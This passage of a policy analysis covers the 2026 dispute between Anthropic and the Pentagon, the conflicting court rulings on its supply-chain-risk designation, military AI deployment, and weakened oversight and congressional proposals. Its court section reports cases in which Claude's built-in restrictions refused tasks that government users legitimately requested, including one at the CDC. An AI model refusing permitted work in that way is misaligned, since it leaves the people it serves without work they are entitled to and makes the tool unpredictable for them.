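| Conduct at issue | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Includes the power to "manipulate" a product |
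| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit and must be filed within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Lin ruled that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and she found no reason to think it would resort to sabotage if it lost an argument. She reasoned that the statute would hardly limit the secretary if a vendor counted as an adversary for asking awkward questions or insisting on contract terms.

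She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a bare statement that none were available. Department regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

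On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and whether the government would have acted the same way without them. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech.

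Lin rejected both points. The department had accepted the same two limits for about two years while granting Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and praising Claude. She took Michael's March 4 email as a sign that officials wanted to punish the company publicly and then quietly reach a deal. Her inference is persuasive, but the refusal clearly mattered too. Michael listed the contract terms first among the things that raised the risk, before he mentioned the press.

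She therefore held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She set aside the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and ruled against agencies that had carried out Trump's order. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling did not require the department to keep buying Claude.

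The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On April 8, during the war with Iran, it refused to suspend the other designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI in wartime. At the May argument, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

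Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (No. 26-1049), and Rao joined it. He held that "manipulate" in the 2018 act doesn't require a bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under his reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it in a way that may "deny" its function to the user. He found that Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not help its case, because the department must keep adopting new versions and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

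*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Katsas also relied on past cases in which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and given it little weight. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But an unexpected refusal would be far more serious in combat, and Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

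The majority excused the lack of advance notice as harmless error. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had denied reconsideration on June 3. Bot Mutiny reports that the judges therefore thought an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. They also held that the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after the decision. Lin had refused to make a similar assumption about § 3252. Her view seems sounder, because an official who has publicly called a decision "final" is less likely to change his mind than one who has yet to decide.

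The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it favored more regulation of AI. Lin had relied mainly on a different kind of speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the department during the negotiations. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower wording of § 3252, so the two statutory rulings are compatible. The rulings on retaliation are much harder to reconcile because Michael's memo was central to both designations.

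Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the neighboring statutory terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She believed Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...".

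The phrase "any person" supports Katsas's reading, and the ordinary meaning of "manipulate" doesn't require malice. But as Henderson points out, his reading has a serious drawback because AI companies routinely train their models to refuse some requests. A secretary could therefore find a similar risk in almost any of these companies and choose which to exclude.

In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (2026) that the designation would not survive a legal challenge, which proved half right. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and given an American company fewer procedural protections than alleged foreign terrorist organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks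 Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026).

The petition was apparently still undecided on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive, which is a small number to base a forecast on. Meanwhile, the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold in the Ninth Circuit, where both sides had asked to wait for the D.C. ruling.

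### What other vendors accepted

The terms other companies agreed to are harder to establish. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked the next week, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the department had allegedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater", and accused them of lying about the arrangement. He was describing a rival that had just replaced his company, so the memo is weak evidence of what the contract says.

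The precise limits in Google's and xAI's agreements are also unclear. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but a vendor that raised no concerns could still train its model to refuse some requests.

An "any lawful use" clause doesn't remove such refusals. If OpenAI's safety layer can block a military request, the company has kept a technical limit, which Anthropic's two contractual promises did not include. Under Katsas's reading, however, the department could treat that layer as a supply chain risk too, so a vendor would keep it only as long as the secretary tolerated it.

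Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in their personal capacities, and so did four technology trade associations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former service secretaries, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute.

### Who should set the limits

A strong democratic argument supports the department's position. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither has much say over a company's usage policy. Companies may also set different rules and change them, which would leave commanders unsure what their tools will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts may review national security decisions but argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Katsas similarly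 wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

Anthropic agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It claimed only the right not to sell its product for uses it believed were unsafe or wrong. Its case is strongest on weapons, because the developer knows a good deal about how its model fails. That argument supports a temporary limit, since a later model might be reliable enough. The company has less special knowledge about surveillance, which is largely a question of civil liberties, though it may understand better than most legislators what its models make possible.

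Both sides accepted that the department could buy from someone else. The lawsuits were about whether it could also label a company a security risk for refusing its terms. Ending the contract would have given the department control over its own systems without a blacklist. Its lawyers replied that ordinary contracting powers would not prevent Claude from reaching those systems through subcontractors. But Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memo, and Lin pointed to existing procurement rules that address it.

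Leaving the limits to "the law" also leaves questions open. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the department's own Directive 3000.09, so the choice there was largely between a limit set by the vendor and one the department sets for itself. There is more law on surveillance, but if Anthropic is right that it has fallen behind the technology, Congress would have to update it.

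## 2026 in practice: deployment, oversight and Congress

Google's Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Officials had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute with Anthropic disrupted that plan. Grok was added 231 days after Hegseth announced at Starbase that it would join the portal in January.

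The strategy's 30-day rule covers newly released models, not the time needed to add a vendor, so the wait did not break it. A fairer test of the rule would be how soon GenAI.mil's users get the next versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Still, 231 days is a long time for a department that had just promised to remove obstacles, even if contract talks or technical work explain some of the delay.

Both new products are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, whereas Hegseth wanted the portal's models available at every classification level. ChatGPT Mil, the military version, offers chat, file handling and custom assistants for planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave filling out travel forms as an example. This is useful, but far from the battle planning that Hegseth described in January.

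The figure of 3 million often cited for GenAI.mil is the number of troops, civilian staff and contractors it is intended for, not the number who use it. The CDAO's measurements of what each tool does for the mission would be more informative than either number.

The other six Pace-Setting Projects are harder to judge from outside. Users were due to give first demonstrations by July 9, but project leaders report their progress to the deputy secretary and Emil Michael, not to the public.

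Not every related development should be credited to these projects. The Pentagon's new drone organizations overlap with Swarm Forge's subject, but they don't show that Swarm Forge's combat units have found better tactics. The Maven Smart System overlaps with Agent Network, but its origins are much older. GAO found agentic AI among a small set of military uses it examined for an October 2026 report, so at least one part of the military is working on agents. Enterprise Agents, however, was supposed to produce a playbook that every office could follow.

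Open Arsenal is the easiest of the remaining three to test. Its goal is to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours, and one timed example would be strong evidence that it can. Ender's Foundry would need evidence that its faster simulations still match what happens in exercises or combat. Project Grant's goal of "dynamic pressure" is so loosely worded that it's hard to think of a result that would count as failure.

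### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a project to search images and video. Its software detects and labels objects in the footage, helping commands find them and alerting analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, also combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow a battle and direct their forces.

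*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that military use of the system and spending on it surged in 2026. One reason was that department leaders ordered it to become a program of record. That status gives a program a formal place in the department's budget plans, so it depends less on support from whoever is in charge that year. The status also makes the system harder to replace if a better one comes along.

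The military reportedly used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. It was still using Claude in late March, weeks after Hegseth had ordered its removal. This suggests that staff found the model useful, or at least hard to replace during a war.

Determining whether Claude made the campaign faster or more accurate would require figures on how many targets staff reviewed with its help, how many of its suggestions they rejected, and how many strikes hit the wrong target, all compared with similar work done without it. The word "use" also covers a wide range of jobs. Ranking targets is much closer to the decision to strike than summarizing intelligence reports, though a summary can still mislead an analyst.

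### New commands and a new name

Hegseth kept reorganizing through the year. On July 1, Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands run operations, while the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces. Hegseth wants the new command to have some of the services' powers too, so that it can get cheap drones and robots into use across the military.

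He gave the planning to a team called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Its chief executive is Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. A one-page memo from West and his deputy, dated November 30, sets the dates, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

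- by December 4, send guidance to the force and tell the services how to set up careers in robotics;
- by December 31, consult Congress on the powers the command would need;
- by January 7, 2027, send Trump a nominee for commander;
- by October 1, 2027, reach "initial operational capability", the point at which the command can start work.

A new combatant command requires a law. The memo says that if Congress does not pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation would probably let the team start on time, but with fewer powers than Hegseth announced.

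In the same speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study led by Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and the defense entrepreneur Palmer Luckey. Former defense officials told The Intercept that the plans were ripe for waste, fraud and abuse. Their concern is understandable because Musk and Luckey both have companies that sell to the Pentagon.

In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) but kept its place in the department. The order changes no existing regulation and does not reflect a technical advance. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said its programs and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".

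By late November, the leadership page on the office's redesigned website no longer named anyone except Stanley and the principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Col. Molly Solsbury was no longer Maven's program director and suggested that several other senior jobs were empty. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven.

Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that reorganizing is normal but that the leadership of a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail". The January strategy puts one accountable leader in charge of each Pace-Setting Project, so it makes little sense to keep secret who is accountable for a larger program that the military already relies on. Security may justify withholding some names, but the office used to publish them.

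### What remained of responsible AI

The same office is also supposed to oversee the older responsible AI program. GAO's October report found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 Pathway were still incomplete as of April 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. In February, the team that runs the program had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. Those posts date from a 2023 memo and include an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured after its move to Michael's organization.

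The Pathway leaves the services and agencies to do most of the work of checking the 378 uses of AI that the department counted in February, a job too large for three people. The staff shortage matters most when those organizations need help or want to learn from one another.

The Responsible AI Working Council existed for that purpose, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway. Air Force officials, who were building their own oversight structure, struggled to find out what others had done.

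This decline began before Hegseth took office, and the council resumed meeting while he was secretary, so his January 2026 strategy can't have caused the gap. But the council still has no charter defining its members' roles or how often it meets, and GAO warns that it "is at risk of lapsing again". The staff shortage is easier to connect to his tenure, because officials tied the unfilled posts to a restructuring that his deputy ordered.

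The Pentagon agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to issue a charter and to address the team's staffing needs. But earlier GAO recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing were still open in May 2026, and GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the military about one use of AI each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so. But four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

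GAO acknowledges that its ten selected cases can't represent all 378. The answers about monitoring still raise a problem for Hegseth's plan to correct faults in the field, which only works if someone is watching for them. Two other answers suggest similar problems. The Marine Corps reported that responsible AI tools were unavailable in its classified environment, and the Air Force reported that vendors revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms.

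### The rules on paper

The 2020 ethical principles appear to remain in force. GAO still describes responsible AI as the department's way of putting them into practice, and treats the January strategy as an addition to that policy. Officials told GAO that their policy branch plans to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy, so the principles could change. The branch is using policy "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare particular uses of AI with current policy to look for gaps and risks.

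Directive 3000.09 was still in force in the summer, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described its human-judgment requirement as established policy. It is less clear whether officials are revising the directive, as some outsiders want. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that it should be updated because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

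Testing faces a more concrete threat, as the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut funding for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. This office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, with ordinary troops and an enemy who fights back. The proposed cut fits with Hegseth's listing of testing among the "blockers", but Congress decides how much the office gets.

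### Was the hurry justified?

The department let its safeguards become understaffed while the amount of AI they had to cover kept growing. Critics argue that it is removing safeguards before it has anything to replace them. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, recommends that Congress establish protections for safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. "Removing" is too strong for much of what happened, since the principles and the directive survived, the council resumed its meetings, and 35 of the Pathway's 64 efforts were complete. The critics' description would be much more accurate if Congress approved the proposed testing cut.

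The department answers that its enemies won't wait. An official told Vincent in August that it was "moving at wartime speed" to deploy new tools faster than adversaries can adapt. Some operational evidence now supports this view. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that military operations in 2026 exposed the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology. It also criticizes the slow use of lessons from modern battlefields in training and doctrine.

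This is stronger than anything in Hegseth's January memo, because it draws on combat experience and comes from people outside the department. But the committee gives equal weight to low munitions stocks and the defense industry's limited capacity, and better software can do only so much about either. Slow buying is also a separate issue from careful testing, so the Pentagon could sign contracts in half the time and still keep its testers.

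It's even harder to see how leaving seven posts empty in the responsible AI team helps the department move faster. Officials told GAO that the team's job was to accelerate adoption by building trust through testing and streamlining rules that get in the way. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". That may be a bit optimistic, since some tests delay useful tools. But the department's own argument for speed is a reason to fill this team's vacant posts.

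### Congress's answer

Existing law mostly requires the Defense Department to provide information, such as notice of changes to Directive 3000.09. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more in its draft of the annual defense policy bill, the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, which it finished on June 10.

The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what the phrase requires. According to the Arms Control Association, military systems covered by the text would have to:

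- let human operators supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or shut them down;
- have fail-safes that allow manual control;
- give operators enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The list restores much of the "governable" principle and would help investigators after a bad strike, but it leaves open how much judgment is "appropriate" for a given weapon. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses so that units could learn from each other's experience.

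Putting the directive's review process into law would also stop Michael's Barrier Removal Board from waiving the review on its own authority, unless the final law allowed exceptions. The testing office would have to check that these systems work as expected against enemies who adapt, which would be difficult with a third of its budget.

The draft would ban the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop the military from using AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, which is a notable weakness because surveillance was one of the two subjects on which Anthropic refused to give way.

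The committee's text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and tells the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted it. It also recommended a robotics and autonomous systems command more than three months before Hegseth announced his own. The senators' position is roughly that the military should move fast while carrying out checks set by law.

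Senate Democrats then blocked their chamber's version of the bill in July over the war with Iran. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). House Republicans also tied the defense bill to a contentious voting bill.

By early December, House and Senate leaders were close to a final text. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that they had agreed to attach three bills restricting AI chip exports and expected to release the whole package within days. Until it is released, it is unclear whether the Senate's rules on human judgment, fail-safes, incident records and nuclear launch will become law.
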